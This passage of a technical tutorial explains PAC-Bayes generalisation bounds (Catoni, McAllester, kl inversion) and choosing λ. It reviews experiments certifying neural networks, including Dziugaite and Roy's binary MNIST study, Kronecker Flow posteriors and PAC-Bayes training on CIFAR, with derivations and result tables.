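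For bounded likelihoods, Catoni's bound for the Bayesian posterior is a monotonic function of the marginal likelihood. McAllester's bound has no such exact relationship to the marginal likelihood. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) notes that the log marginal likelihood contains the plain KL divergence, while McAllester's penalty puts it under a square root.

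### Why tuning λ on the data has a price

The best λ in the table depends on r(Q) and KL(Q‖P), which are unknown until training ends. Each λ has its own set of samples on which the bound fails, so trying a hundred values and reporting the smallest result creates the same selection problem as in the example of the thousand coin-flipping networks.

In some cases the best λ does not depend on the sample. With a uniform prior over M networks and a Q that puts all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence is ln M. The best λ for the linear form is then known beforehand, and the result is exactly the union bound for a list of M networks. For one network chosen before seeing the data, the best λ in Catoni's own form depends only on that network's true risk. This risk is unknown but does not vary with the sample, so Catoni can minimize the bound over λ without weakening the guarantee. In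 his example, a fixed network that makes errors on 20% of 1,000 examples has a risk of at most 24.02% at 99% confidence, with λ = 234.

This shortcut fails once Q depends on the data, but some published papers have used it by mistake. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) describes two examples, by Hellström and Durisi (2020) and by Guedj and Pujol (2021). Both pairs derived a bound for a fixed parameter and then optimised the parameter without accounting for the choice. Hellström and Durisi corrected their bound the following year.

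Choosing λ from a grid loosens the bound only slightly. For a grid of m values listed in advance, the union bound replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ). A grid of all the integers from 1 to n would add ln n, which is 11.0 in the example, while the twelve powers of e up to n would add only 2.5. Catoni uses all the powers of some number α above 1 and gives α^k the share 1/((k+1)(k+2)) of δ. These shares sum to 1, so the grid can be infinite. With α = 2, the grid value nearest the optimum is 2^16 = 65,536, which adds ln(17 × 18) = 5.7 to a numerator of about 1,003 and raises the limit from 5.69% to 5.71%. The optimum happens to lie close to a power of 2 here, but even if it fell midway between two of them, the limit would be about 5.9%.

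None of this restricts the λ used in training. One can train with a dozen values of λ, keep whichever posterior one prefers, and certify it with a bound that has no λ or uses a λ fixed separately. Alquier notes that a poor λ only loosens the bound for a posterior found by other means, but also makes the predictor worse for a Gibbs posterior.

### One bound for every λ

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also prove a version that needs no grid. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q and every λ > 0 at once,

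R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −(λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ].

This bound is Catoni's formula with the ln(2√n) of the kl bound added, and its proof starts from the kl bound. The slightly smaller 2 + √(2n) can replace 2√n.

Apply the change of measure to two coins, one that lands on "wrong" with probability r(Q) and one with probability R(Q). Let the function be −a for "wrong" and 0 for "right", with a > 0. The inequality becomes

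−a r(Q) − ln( 1 − R(Q)(1 − e^{−a}) ) ≤ kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ).

The right side is at most b = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n by the kl bound. Setting a = λ/n and solving for R(Q) gives the formula above. Only the kl bound can fail, with probability at most δ, and it does not involve λ. The other steps are algebra that holds for every a, so λ may depend on the data in any way.

The best λ recovers the kl bound exactly. When R(Q) is at least r(Q), the largest value of the left side over all a > 0 equals the binary kl itself. A candidate risk p above r(Q) therefore satisfies kl(r(Q)‖p) ≤ b exactly when it lies below Catoni's limit for every λ. The largest such p is the result of kl inversion, and it is also the smallest of Catoni's limits. The best λ has a simple form too:

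λ/n = ln( p(1 − r(Q)) / (r(Q)(1 − p)) ),

the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of error at the certified limit p and the odds of error in training. In the example the odds are 0.0605 and 0.0204, their ratio is 2.97, and its logarithm is 1.09. With no training mistakes the best λ is infinite, and the formula reduces to 1 − e^{−b}, as kl inversion did.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use this version in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, for language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. They minimise over λ on the training examples. They explain that this needs neither held-out data nor a union bound, because the same bound already holds for every λ. In their comparison, the square-root bounds were looser by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

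For training, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest alternating between improving Q with λ fixed and updating λ with Q fixed. The optimal posterior is again a Gibbs distribution, but its temperature now depends on the data. The bound is not convex in λ, and they call finding the global optimum tedious.

### When the two families differ

Optimising over λ turns the linear form into the square-root bound and Catoni's own form into the kl bound, apart from the term ln(2√n) and the penalty for choosing λ. The gap in the example, 11% against 6%, therefore comes from how each proof treats the variance of a rare error, not from whether the bound has a λ. The gap closes when errors are common, as it did between the square-root and kl bounds. At an empirical error of 40%, both forms give 49.1%, with λ/n near 0.37.

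The one advantage of a fixed λ over the kl bound is that it avoids the ln(2√n) term. This lowers the limit by about 0.015 percentage points when the KL divergence is 1,000, far less than a poor guess at λ would raise it. When Q equals P, it lowers the limit by about 0.1 points, from 2.25% to 2.14%.

As training objectives, the families weigh the KL divergence differently. With λ fixed, the objective λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) keeps the same trade-off between r(Q) and the divergence throughout training. In McAllester's bound, the trade-off changes with Q. The β of its optimal posterior is, apart from small constants, the best λ for the linear form, recomputed as the divergence changes. Each further unit of divergence adds less to the square root when the divergence is already large, so a posterior far from the prior is penalized less for moving further.

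## Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 experiment on binary MNIST

Computing either bound requires a posterior whose training error and KL divergence can be evaluated numerically. These are too hard to compute for the Gibbs posterior of a neural network. Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, therefore built a posterior by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained network, with a separate amount of noise for each weight.

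### Noise from a sensitivity analysis

Langford and Caruana's procedure works on any trained network. For each weight in turn, with the others held fixed, they search for the noise variance that lowers training accuracy by a chosen target, such as 1 or 5 percentage points. Adding noise to all the weights at once usually lowers accuracy by more than the target, so they rescale every variance by one common factor until the total drop matches it. They then estimate r(Q) by sampling noisy networks, and compute the KL divergence from a prior with mean zero and the same variance for every weight.

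Langford and Caruana trained networks with two hidden units on two problems, one with 100 synthetic examples in which only one of 25 inputs carried information, and one with 200 examples from the public ADULT dataset. The resulting bounds were not vacuous and were two to three orders of magnitude below the best available bound for the network without noise. They were less useful for deciding when to stop training, because the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, whereas the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other.

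The method does not work for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy explain that when a network has far more weights than it needs, changing a single weight often barely affects its classifications, so varying one weight at a time cannot identify which weights matter.

### The training objective

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the search with gradient descent on the bound. They used 55,000 MNIST training images and grouped the ten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. Their networks had one to three fully connected hidden layers. They first trained each network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 20 passes through the data, until it made almost no training mistakes. They then used the trained weights as the starting means of a Gaussian posterior and ran another 200,000 steps of gradient descent, adjusting the mean m_i and standard deviation s_i of every weight to lower the bound.

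Both Q and P give each weight an independent bell curve. The KL formula is the one used with Catoni's bound, except that each weight now has its own noise s_i and the prior has a mean a_i that need not be zero:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ_i [ (m_i − a_i)²/σ² + s_i²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s_i²) ].

Training and the final certificate both need this formula, and it is exact. Restricting Q to Gaussians costs tightness but leaves the guarantee intact.

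The first term in the brackets grows as a weight's mean moves away from its prior mean, and the other terms together grow as its noise departs from the prior's. These other terms add nothing to the KL divergence for a weight with as much noise as the prior, and 1.8 for a weight with a tenth as much. Dziugaite and Roy's network with one layer of 600 hidden units has about 471,000 weights and ended with a KL divergence of 5,144, or 0.011 per weight. Even if no mean had moved, only about 2,800 weights, or 0.6% of them, could have had their noise cut to a tenth of the prior's.

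Dziugaite and Roy made three further substitutions for training only. Small changes in the weights usually leave the count of mistakes unchanged, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Dziugaite and Roy therefore minimised the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^{−yf})/ln 2, where f is the network's output and y is +1 or −1. This loss is 1 at f = 0, larger for wrong answers and between 0 and 1 for right ones, so it is never below the count of mistakes. Like cross-entropy in general, it has no upper limit, but Dziugaite and Roy applied the theorem to the count of mistakes and only then replaced the count with the larger logistic loss. The objective is therefore still an upper bound on R(Q), apart from a small rounding step described below.

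They also used the square-root form in place of kl inversion. When the KL divergence is large, the inverted bound is just below 100% and nearly flat, so gradient descent makes little progress on it, while the square-root form still has a useful slope. They tried another objective with KL/(n − 1) outside any square root, which approximates the inverted bound when training errors are near zero, and the results were no different.

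The remaining difficulty is that r(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks. To handle this, the algorithm uses reparametrisation. At each step it draws one vector ξ of standard normal numbers and sets each weight to w_i = m_i + s_i ξ_i. Since the randomness comes from ξ, ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the loss with respect to m_i and s_i. If g_i is the derivative with respect to w_i, the derivatives with respect to m_i and s_i are g_i and g_i ξ_i, and their averages over ξ are exactly the derivatives of the average loss. A single draw gives a noisy estimate, which may lead to a worse Q, but the theorem holds for whichever Q the algorithm produces.

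At a minimum of the objective, this rule gives a simple formula for the noise. Averaged over ξ, g_i ξ_i equals s_i h_i, where h_i is the average curvature of the training loss along weight i. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

1/s_i² = 1/σ² + β h_i.

Here β is the constant from McAllester's optimal posterior, about 47,700 for the 600-unit network at the end of training. A weight keeps the prior's noise if the loss is flat along it, but gets less noise and adds more to the divergence if the loss curves steeply. Like Langford and Caruana's sensitivity analysis, the formula determines how much noise each weight gets, but it does so for all weights together.

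### Why the prior sits at the random initialisation

Langford and Caruana centred their prior on zero, while Dziugaite and Roy centred theirs on the random weights from which SGD started. These weights do not depend on any image, so the prior is valid.

Centring the prior on the initial weights instead of at zero lowers the divergence a great deal. Dziugaite and Roy drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.04, truncated at two standard deviations, so the squares of 471,000 such weights sum to about 583. Their optimisation started from a prior variance of e^{−6}, or about 0.0025. At that variance, a zero-centred prior would give a mean-shift term of about 118,000 even to a network still at its initialisation, which is more than twenty times the total divergence they ended up with.

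Dziugaite and Roy obtained much better bounds by centring the prior on the random initialisation than by centring it on zero, and they explain the advantage by symmetry. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's weight vector but not its predictions, so weight distributions that give the same predictions can still have a positive KL divergence. If the prior treats all orderings of the units alike, spreading Q evenly over the orderings lowers the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. For 600 units this saving could reach log 600!, or about 3,240, but Dziugaite and Roy judge the calculation intractable. The random initialisation already gives each unit its own starting point, and SGD is unlikely to undo many of these differences.

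### From the objective to the certificate

The prior standard deviation σ also needs a value, and no single value suits every network. The optimisation adjusts σ² during training, which the theorem does not allow. Dziugaite and Roy use a union bound to make the final bound valid, as Langford and Caruana had done. They allow only the variances 0.1 × e^{−j/100} for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the j-th variance a share 6/(π²j²) of δ, so that the shares sum to 1. After training, they round σ² to a neighbouring allowed value.

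The grid loosens the bound very little. If the final variance is near the initial e^{−6}, then j is about 370 and the union bound adds about 12 to the divergence of 5,144. Rounding the variance to the grid adds at most about 3 for 471,000 weights, because neighbouring variances differ by only 1%. If each variance were instead e times the next, rounding alone could add about 29,000.

The certificate also needs r(Q), measured in actual mistakes. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from Q, measured their errors on the training images, and applied a confidence bound to the result. With probability at least 1 − δ′,

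kl( r̂ ‖ r(Q) ) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/150,000,

where r̂ is the average error of the drawn networks. They set δ′ = 0.01 and inverted the inequality to get an upper limit on r(Q), between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points above r̂. The PAC-Bayes bound has δ = 0.025, so the certificate holds with probability at least 96.5%. Here the probability covers the random draws of networks as well as the draw of the data. For the 600-unit network, 1,000 draws instead of 150,000 would have raised the certificate by about three percentage points.

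The last step is to invert the binary kl by Newton's method, starting from the square-root bound. Dziugaite and Roy use five iterations. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound, because the binary kl is convex in the risk and the iterates approach the solution from above.

For the 600-unit network, the upper limit on r(Q) is 2.8%, the KL divergence is 5,144, and n = 55,000. Dziugaite and Roy use an older version of the kl bound, with ln(n/δ) in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator. The grid adds about 12 to the numerator, so the right-hand side is (5,144 + 12 + 14.6)/54,999, or 0.0940. The square-root formula then gives an error bound of 2.8% + √(0.0940/2), or 24.5%. Newton's method, started from that value, lowers the bound to 16.8% after one step and 16.1% after two, which is the number in their paper.

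### Results

| Hidden layers | Weights | SGD test error | Stochastic training error | Stochastic test error | KL(Q‖P) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
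| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

SGD, the optimisation of the bound and the certificates all used the same 55,000 images, and the 10,000 test images served only as a check. Each certificate individually holds with probability at least 96.5%, so all six for the true labels hold together with probability at least 79%.

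The certificates are five to six times the stochastic networks' test error. Almost all of the gap comes from the KL divergence. If the divergence were zero and the training error stayed at 2.8%, the certificate for the 600-unit network would be about 3.3%. Ordinary test-set bounds for the SGD networks are only about half a percentage point above their measured error of 1.3% to 1.8%, so the method was far from competitive in 2017 as a way to certify a network on this task. The result was interesting because the networks had 6 to 43 times as many weights as training images, and earlier bounds were useless at this size. Dziugaite and Roy give upper limits of 26 to 187 million on the networks' VC dimensions.

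They also tested a bound based on the path norm. For a network with one hidden layer, this norm is the sum, over every path from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. On a 600-unit network, the bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen noticeably below chance. Strong regularisation of the path norm could keep the bound below 100%, but then the training error stayed at 20% to 30%.

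The divergence grows slowly with network size. When the network grows from two layers of 300 units to two layers of 1,200, the number of weights rises sevenfold, but the divergence rises by less than half. A weight that the larger network does not need can keep its mean and noise close to the prior's, adding almost nothing to the divergence.

The random-label run was a check that the method does not certify memorisation. Ordinary training took 120 passes to fit the random labels almost perfectly. After optimisation the divergence was 201,131, and the square-root term alone was 135%. Inverting the binary kl always gives an error bound below 100%, but here it was about 99%, which is useless when guessing has an error of 50%. In principle the optimiser could have reached a bound of about 52% by returning Q to the prior, where the training error is near 50% and the divergence near zero, but it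 did not get there in 500,000 steps.

All these certificates concern the stochastic network, whose test error is about twice that of the SGD network it came from. Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why SGD works, so they checked whether the optimisation had moved far from the SGD solution. On the true labels, the SGD weights were closer to the mean of Q than any of 10,000 networks drawn from Q, with distance measured in units of each weight's noise. This is a mild test in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, because passing it means only that the typical weight moved by less than about one standard deviation of its noise. Still, the result supports their hypothesis that SGD finds solutions surrounded by a large region of networks that are nearly as good.

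### The cost of independent weights

Dziugaite and Roy suspected that independent noise varied the weights less than the network could tolerate. If two weights can vary without raising the error only when they change together, independent noise has to be small on both. They proposed learning the correlations within small groups of weights. *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (2019) tested a version with correlations inside blocks of weights and found that the estimated complexity fell by about 10% on the harder MNIST tasks.

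Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, estimated how much the bound could improve with any posterior richer than independent Gaussians. They drew approximate samples from the Gibbs posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the weights by simulating the motion of a particle on the loss surface. They estimated the divergence with the identity from Catoni's thermodynamics, averaging the training loss as the inverse temperature rises from zero. On MNIST with odd and even digits as the two classes, and a prior that used no data, a small network with independent Gaussian weights had a certificate of 16.4%, compared with an estimated 10.8% for the Gibbs posterior. The Gibbs posterior had nearly twice the divergence but a training error of 4.0%, against 9.6% for the Gaussian.

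The 10.8% is an estimate, not a certified bound, because the samples come from a Markov chain. They are not independent, and nobody can fully verify that the chain has reached its target distribution. The most cautious of the three estimates that Ujváry and colleagues computed is 11.8%, still more than four points below the bound obtained with independent Gaussians. The restriction to independent Gaussians thus seems to cause a good part of the looseness on this task, though even the estimated optimum is more than twice the Gibbs posterior's test error of 4.2%.

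### Noise against divergence

Every certificate of this kind depends on the same trade-off. More noise lowers the divergence, because a given shift of the means is then smaller relative to the noise, but it also makes the predictions worse. The method works only if some noise level makes the divergence small compared with n while leaving the network usable.

Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, evaluated a system of networks for which no such amount exists. They trained 20 pairs of small solvers, one for each iteration, to reconstruct medical images from low-dose CT scans. Their prior extends Dziugaite and Roy's to a sequence of networks. It starts at the initialisation and takes a random step from each pair to the next. The prior and posterior have the same noise standard deviation ς, so the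 logarithm in the Gaussian formula is zero and the divergence is D/(2ς²), where D is the sum of the squared distances that the weights move between iterations. For the CT networks, D was 3,819.

| Noise ς | KL(Q‖P) | Training error of the noisy networks | Bound divided by trivial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 0.0022 | 733 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 1.57 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁵ | 6.45 | 7.8 |
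| 1 | 1.9 × 10³ | 1,100 | 0.85 |

The error is a weighted sum over the iterations of how far each solver falls short of the exact solution, and it is 0.0011 for the networks without noise. Noise of 0.0003 or less leaves the error unchanged but gives a divergence above 10¹⁰, which is far too large for 2,000 training images. For the bound to beat the trivial one, the divergence has to fall below about 3,500. That takes noise of at least 0.73, which makes the networks useless. The ratio of 0.85 in the last row means little, because by then both bounds exceed the error of the original networks by more than six orders of magnitude. The training images were also neighbouring slices from nine patients, so the i.i.d. assumption fails and no value of ς would have given a real guarantee.

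Several differences from the MNIST experiment probably contribute. A classifier's answer changes only when its output crosses zero, whereas any disturbance of a reconstruction adds error. Dziugaite and Roy also had 27 times as many examples, and their optimisation gave each weight its own noise level and moved the means towards values where the noise did less harm. Häusner and colleagues used one noise level for all weights and did not train the CT networks against the bound.

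On a much smaller problem, filling in missing entries of a matrix, the same construction did give an informative bound on the error sum. The solver had 808 weights and 2,048 training examples. With ς about 0.10, the divergence was 951 and the bound was 0.218, against a trivial bound of 0.375 and an estimated true value of 0.017. The bound relies on estimated constants, so it is not a certificate either. Häusner and colleagues obtained it by adding to the training loss a small penalty on the movement of the weights, which reduced D from 53.6 to 20.2 and the bound from 0.341 to 0.218. The solver trained with the penalty was slightly more accurate. Larger penalties tightened the bound further, to 0.095, but reduced accuracy.

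## Catoni's bound as the training objective

With λ fixed, training on Catoni's bound means minimising r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. If the loss is cross-entropy, this is variational Bayes with an extra weight on the KL term. The optimiser can draw random weights, as Dziugaite and Roy's did. One more unit of divergence always adds 1/λ to the objective, whereas under their square-root bound it added about 1/47,700 at the end of training and would have added about 1/7,500 at a divergence of 100.

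The linear form also works with more kinds of posterior. If the divergence has no exact formula, the optimiser must estimate it from random draws. The errors average out in a plain sum, but under a square root the gradient of the divergence is divided by the root of the divergence, and the average of a ratio of noisy estimates is not the ratio of their averages. Square-root objectives therefore suit Gaussian posteriors, whose divergence has an exact formula.

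Catoni's bound requires a choice of λ. In 2009, Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand compared the kl bound and Catoni's bound as training objectives for linear classifiers. According to *Dichotomize and Generalize* (Letarte, Germain and colleagues, 2019), minimising the kl bound gave tighter guarantees but lower accuracy, because it kept the classifier too close to the prior. The most accurate classifiers came from minimising Catoni's bound with λ/n chosen by cross-validation. λ then acts as an ordinary regularisation strength, and the objective resembles that of a support vector machine. Letarte and colleagues extended the method to networks whose units output only +1 or −1.

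Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *Differentiable PAC–Bayes Objectives with Partially Aggregated Neural Networks*, instead minimised a version of Catoni's bound that covers a grid of λ values, with spacing set by a number α slightly above 1. This lets λ be chosen after seeing the data. With α = 1.01, it adds about 24 to the divergence in the standing example (n = 60,000, an empirical error of 2% and a divergence of 1,000). Their networks end in a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. If the weights of that sum are Gaussian, the unit's average output has a smooth closed formula, so gradient descent can use the expected number of mistakes directly, without a surrogate loss.

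### Correlated weights in Kronecker Flow

Huang, Touati and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, used the linear form to train posteriors with correlated weights. They compared two bounds. The one they call McAllester's is the kl bound with the older constants that Dziugaite and Roy used. The one they call Catoni's is

R(Q) ≤ [ 1/(1 − 1/(2β)) ] × [ r(Q) + β (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ], for a fixed β > 1/2.

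Here β = n/λ, so a larger β penalizes the divergence more heavily. The β in McAllester's optimal posterior corresponds to λ instead. The formula follows from the simplified version of Catoni's bound because 1 − e^{−x} ≥ x − x²/2.

The simplest of their correlated posteriors is still Gaussian. For a weight matrix with 600 rows and 784 columns, a full table of correlations would need about 110 billion numbers. Huang and colleagues start instead from a matrix E of independent standard normal numbers, multiply each entry by its own scale from a matrix S, and then set

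W = M + A(E∘S)B,

where M holds the means and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The matrix A mixes the rows and B mixes the columns, and together they add fewer than 500,000 numbers to learn. Both are triangular with ones on the diagonal, so their determinants equal 1. The determinant of the whole covariance is then just the product of the squared scales, and the divergence stays exact and cheap. Huang and colleagues call this posterior K-Linear. In K-Diag, a more restricted variant, each weight's noise is the product of a row scale and a column scale, so it cannot even represent arbitrary independent noise.

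K-Nonlinear replaces A and B with invertible nonlinear maps, known as normalising flows. Its density is no longer Gaussian, but one can compute it by tracking how much the map stretches or shrinks volume. The divergence becomes the average, over standard normal draws ε, of

ln q₀(ε) − ln |det ∂g/∂ε| − ln p(g(ε)),

where g is the map, q₀ the standard normal density and p the density of the prior. The first term has an exact average, and the second is zero because Huang and colleagues chose maps that preserve volume. The third has to come from sampling.

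They tested the posteriors on all ten MNIST digits, with the prior centred on the random initialisation and no data held out. The table gives results for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Every bound in the table is the kl bound, computed after training.

| Network | Training objective | Posterior | Training error | Test error | KL(Q‖P) | Bound |
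|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 units | Square root | Independent | 6.6% | 6.7% | 5,968 | 23.8% |
| 600 units | Square root | K-Linear | 6.1% | 6.0% | 5,292 | 21.7% |
| 600 units | Catoni | Independent | 8.0% | 7.8% | 5,001 | 24.1% |
| 600 units | Catoni | K-Linear | 8.1% | 8.0% | 4,334 | 22.9% |
| 600 units | Catoni | K-Nonlinear | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4,725 | 20.4% |
| LeNet-5 | Catoni | Independent | 2.1% | 2.3% | 3,177 | 10.8% |
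| LeNet-5 | Catoni | K-Diag | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3,477 | 13.0% |
| LeNet-5 | Catoni | K-Linear | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2,913 | 10.1% |
| LeNet-5 | Catoni | K-Nonlinear | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2,873 | 10.0% |

With two hidden layers, the best Gaussian posterior reached 25.3% and K-Nonlinear 22.5%. Correlations therefore lower the bound by two to four percentage points on the fully connected networks and by less than one on LeNet-5. This agrees with Ujváry and colleagues' finding that independent noise accounts for some, but not most, of the looseness.

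The Gaussian rows of the table are close to proper certificates. Huang and colleagues trained the prior variance and did not round it to the grid afterwards, but for a network of this size rounding adds only about 3 to the divergence. The K-Nonlinear rows are less certain because their divergence is estimated, and an estimate that is too low makes the bound too low. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error but report no margin for it, and the limit is very loose. For 477,000 weights and a map that never stretches distances, it takes about 18 million draws to guarantee an estimate within 500 units at 99% confidence. (The theorem as stated limits overestimates, and a certificate needs a limit on underestimates, but the same proof covers both.) The real sampling error is probably far smaller. For a standard normal vector of that length, the sampled term varies by about 490 from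 draw to draw, so a hundred draws would determine the bound to within roughly 0.1 percentage points. The gain from K-Nonlinear is therefore believable but not certified.

### Why the best β exceeds 1

Huang and colleagues remark, without proof, that the best β in their formula is always larger than 1, which makes the bound more conservative than Bayesian inference. The proof is short. Write b for (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n and set the derivative with respect to β to zero. The result is β² − β = r(Q)/(2b), so

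β = ½ ( 1 + √(1 + 2r(Q)/b) ).

The formula's best β equals 1 when there are no training mistakes and is larger otherwise. The best β for Catoni's own bound can be below 1. In the standing example, the formula is best at β = 1.42, where the limit is 6.8%, while Catoni's own form is best at λ/n = 1.09, or β = 0.92, where the limit is 5.7%. The formula's best β is higher because the formula uses the approximation 1 − e^{−x} ≥ x − x²/2, which is poor when x = 1/β is large.

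That approximation probably explains why Catoni's objective did slightly worse than the square root with Gaussian posteriors. For the 600-unit network with independent noise, the formula above gives a β of about 1.36 at the end of training. The square-root run ended with an equivalent β of about 1.12, and minimising the kl bound that Huang and colleagues finally reported would have called for 0.7 to 0.8. Both objectives therefore penalised the divergence too heavily. Catoni's penalised it more, and its run ended with a lower divergence and a higher error than the square-root run.

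Huang and colleagues trained β along with the weights. This is legitimate because they used the formula only as an objective and reported the kl bound, which holds for any Q. Once β follows its best value, though, the objective is no longer linear. Substituting the best β gives

r(Q) + b + √( b² + 2 b r(Q) ).

PAC-Bayes with Backprop obtains the same expression, apart from a logarithmic term, from its refined version of Pinsker's inequality.

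The surrogate loss also increases the relative weight of the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues divided the cross-entropy by ln 10, which with ten classes does not give an upper bound on the number of mistakes, although they describe it as one. A network can misread a digit while giving the right answer a probability of 0.4, and the scaled loss is then 0.40, when an upper bound would have to be at least 1. Dividing by ln 2 would have worked, since a wrong answer means that the right class has a probability of at most one half. The error does not affect the certificates, which are computed from actual mistakes, but dividing by ln 10 makes the KL term 2.3 times as heavy relative to the cross-entropy. With β at 1.36, the KL term's total weight is about three times that in ordinary variational Bayes.

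The heavier penalty reduces accuracy. When Huang and colleagues trained LeNet-5 as an ordinary Bayesian network, the test error was 0.9% with independent noise and 0.6% with K-Nonlinear, compared with 2.3% and 2.1% in the table. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) weakened the penalty by multiplying the KL term by 0.0001 during training. This lowered the stochastic network's error but raised the divergence and the final certificate.

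### Training the prior as well

Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, set out to match the accuracy of ordinary training without its tuning. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Unlocking Tuning-free Generalization*. Their objective is

r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(γn) + γK,

where r(Q) is now the average cross-entropy and γ is λ/n. For losses between 0 and 1, the linear form of Catoni's bound has K = 1/8. Zhang and colleagues replace this worst case with a K defined by the prior. For networks drawn from P, the average of e^{γ(R(w) − loss)} over examples must not exceed e^{γ²K} for any γ between two preset limits, 0.5 and 10 in their experiments.

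This condition allows cross-entropy, even though that loss has no upper limit. A risk bound fails when the training loss is misleadingly low. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the loss on a single example can be below the network's risk by at most the risk itself. Zhang and colleagues show that a finite K exists whenever the loss has a finite second moment.

They centre the prior on the random initialisation and train its variance, using either one value for the whole network or one per layer. K depends on this variance, so before training they estimate it by drawing ten networks from the prior at each of several variances, averaging the exponentials over the training set, and interpolating. The best γ is √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(nK)), clipped to the preset limits. When γ lies between those limits, the last two terms of the objective become 2√(K(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n), which equals the square-root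 margin when K = 1/8. As in Huang and colleagues' experiments, training the free parameter removes the linear trade-off that distinguishes Catoni's objective.

Training the prior variance on the data breaks the rule that P must be fixed beforehand. Zhang and colleagues correct for this with a finer version of Dziugaite and Roy's grid. They cover the range of allowed variances with closely spaced points, take a union bound over the points, and add the most that the objective can change between neighbours. For k trained variances, this adds roughly k/(γ₁n) times a logarithm to the bound, where γ₁ is the lower limit on γ. On their settings, with 50,000 images and ten million weights of typical size at most 1, the added term is about 0.002 for one variance and 0.05 for twenty, which is small compared with the cross-entropy of 2.3 for random guessing among ten classes. The term is small because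 the theorem already covers every posterior, so the union bound only has to cover the k numbers that define the prior.

The table compares test accuracy without data augmentation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. SGD and Adam are the standard optimisers, and the last column in each group shows Zhang and colleagues' method with one prior variance per layer.

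| Network | CIFAR-10: SGD | Adam | PAC-Bayes | CIFAR-100: SGD | Adam | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 66.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| VGG19 | 90.2% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 64.5% | 58.8% | 62.3% |
| ResNet18 | 89.9% | 87.5% | 89.3% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 68.9% |
| ResNet34 | 90.0% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 69.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 91.8% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 72.2% |

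The method beats Adam in all ten comparisons. It beats SGD in four and loses to it in six, with an average difference close to zero. Zhang and colleagues searched over learning rate, weight decay, momentum and injected noise for the baselines and picked the best settings on the test set, which favours the baselines. The PAC-Bayes method used one learning rate throughout. It was also less sensitive to batch size. When they raised the batch from 128 to 2,048 images, SGD lost 6.8 points with VGG13 on CIFAR-100 and the PAC-Bayes method lost nothing. On graph networks, where the baseline search covered 144 settings per network and dataset, the two approaches were within three points of each other.

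The choice of K seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure on a nine-layer convolutional network with two earlier bounds for unbounded losses, which have a larger K. On CIFAR-10, both bounds were above 5, more than twice the cross-entropy of an untrained network, and hardly fell during training. Test accuracy was about 78% with these bounds and 85% with Zhang and colleagues' K.

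### A regulariser rather than a certificate

Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies without a certificate for the finished networks, and the value of their objective would not serve as one.

Minimising the bound does not fit the training images completely, so a second stage keeps the noise learned in the first stage fixed and continues training on the noisy training loss alone. Without the second stage, VGG13 and ResNet18 are about 10% less accurate on CIFAR-10. The theorem holds for every Q, so one could still obtain a guarantee by recomputing the bound at the end. But the second stage does not penalise the divergence, which may grow. Zhang and colleagues also predict with the mean of the posterior, a single network that the bound does not cover.

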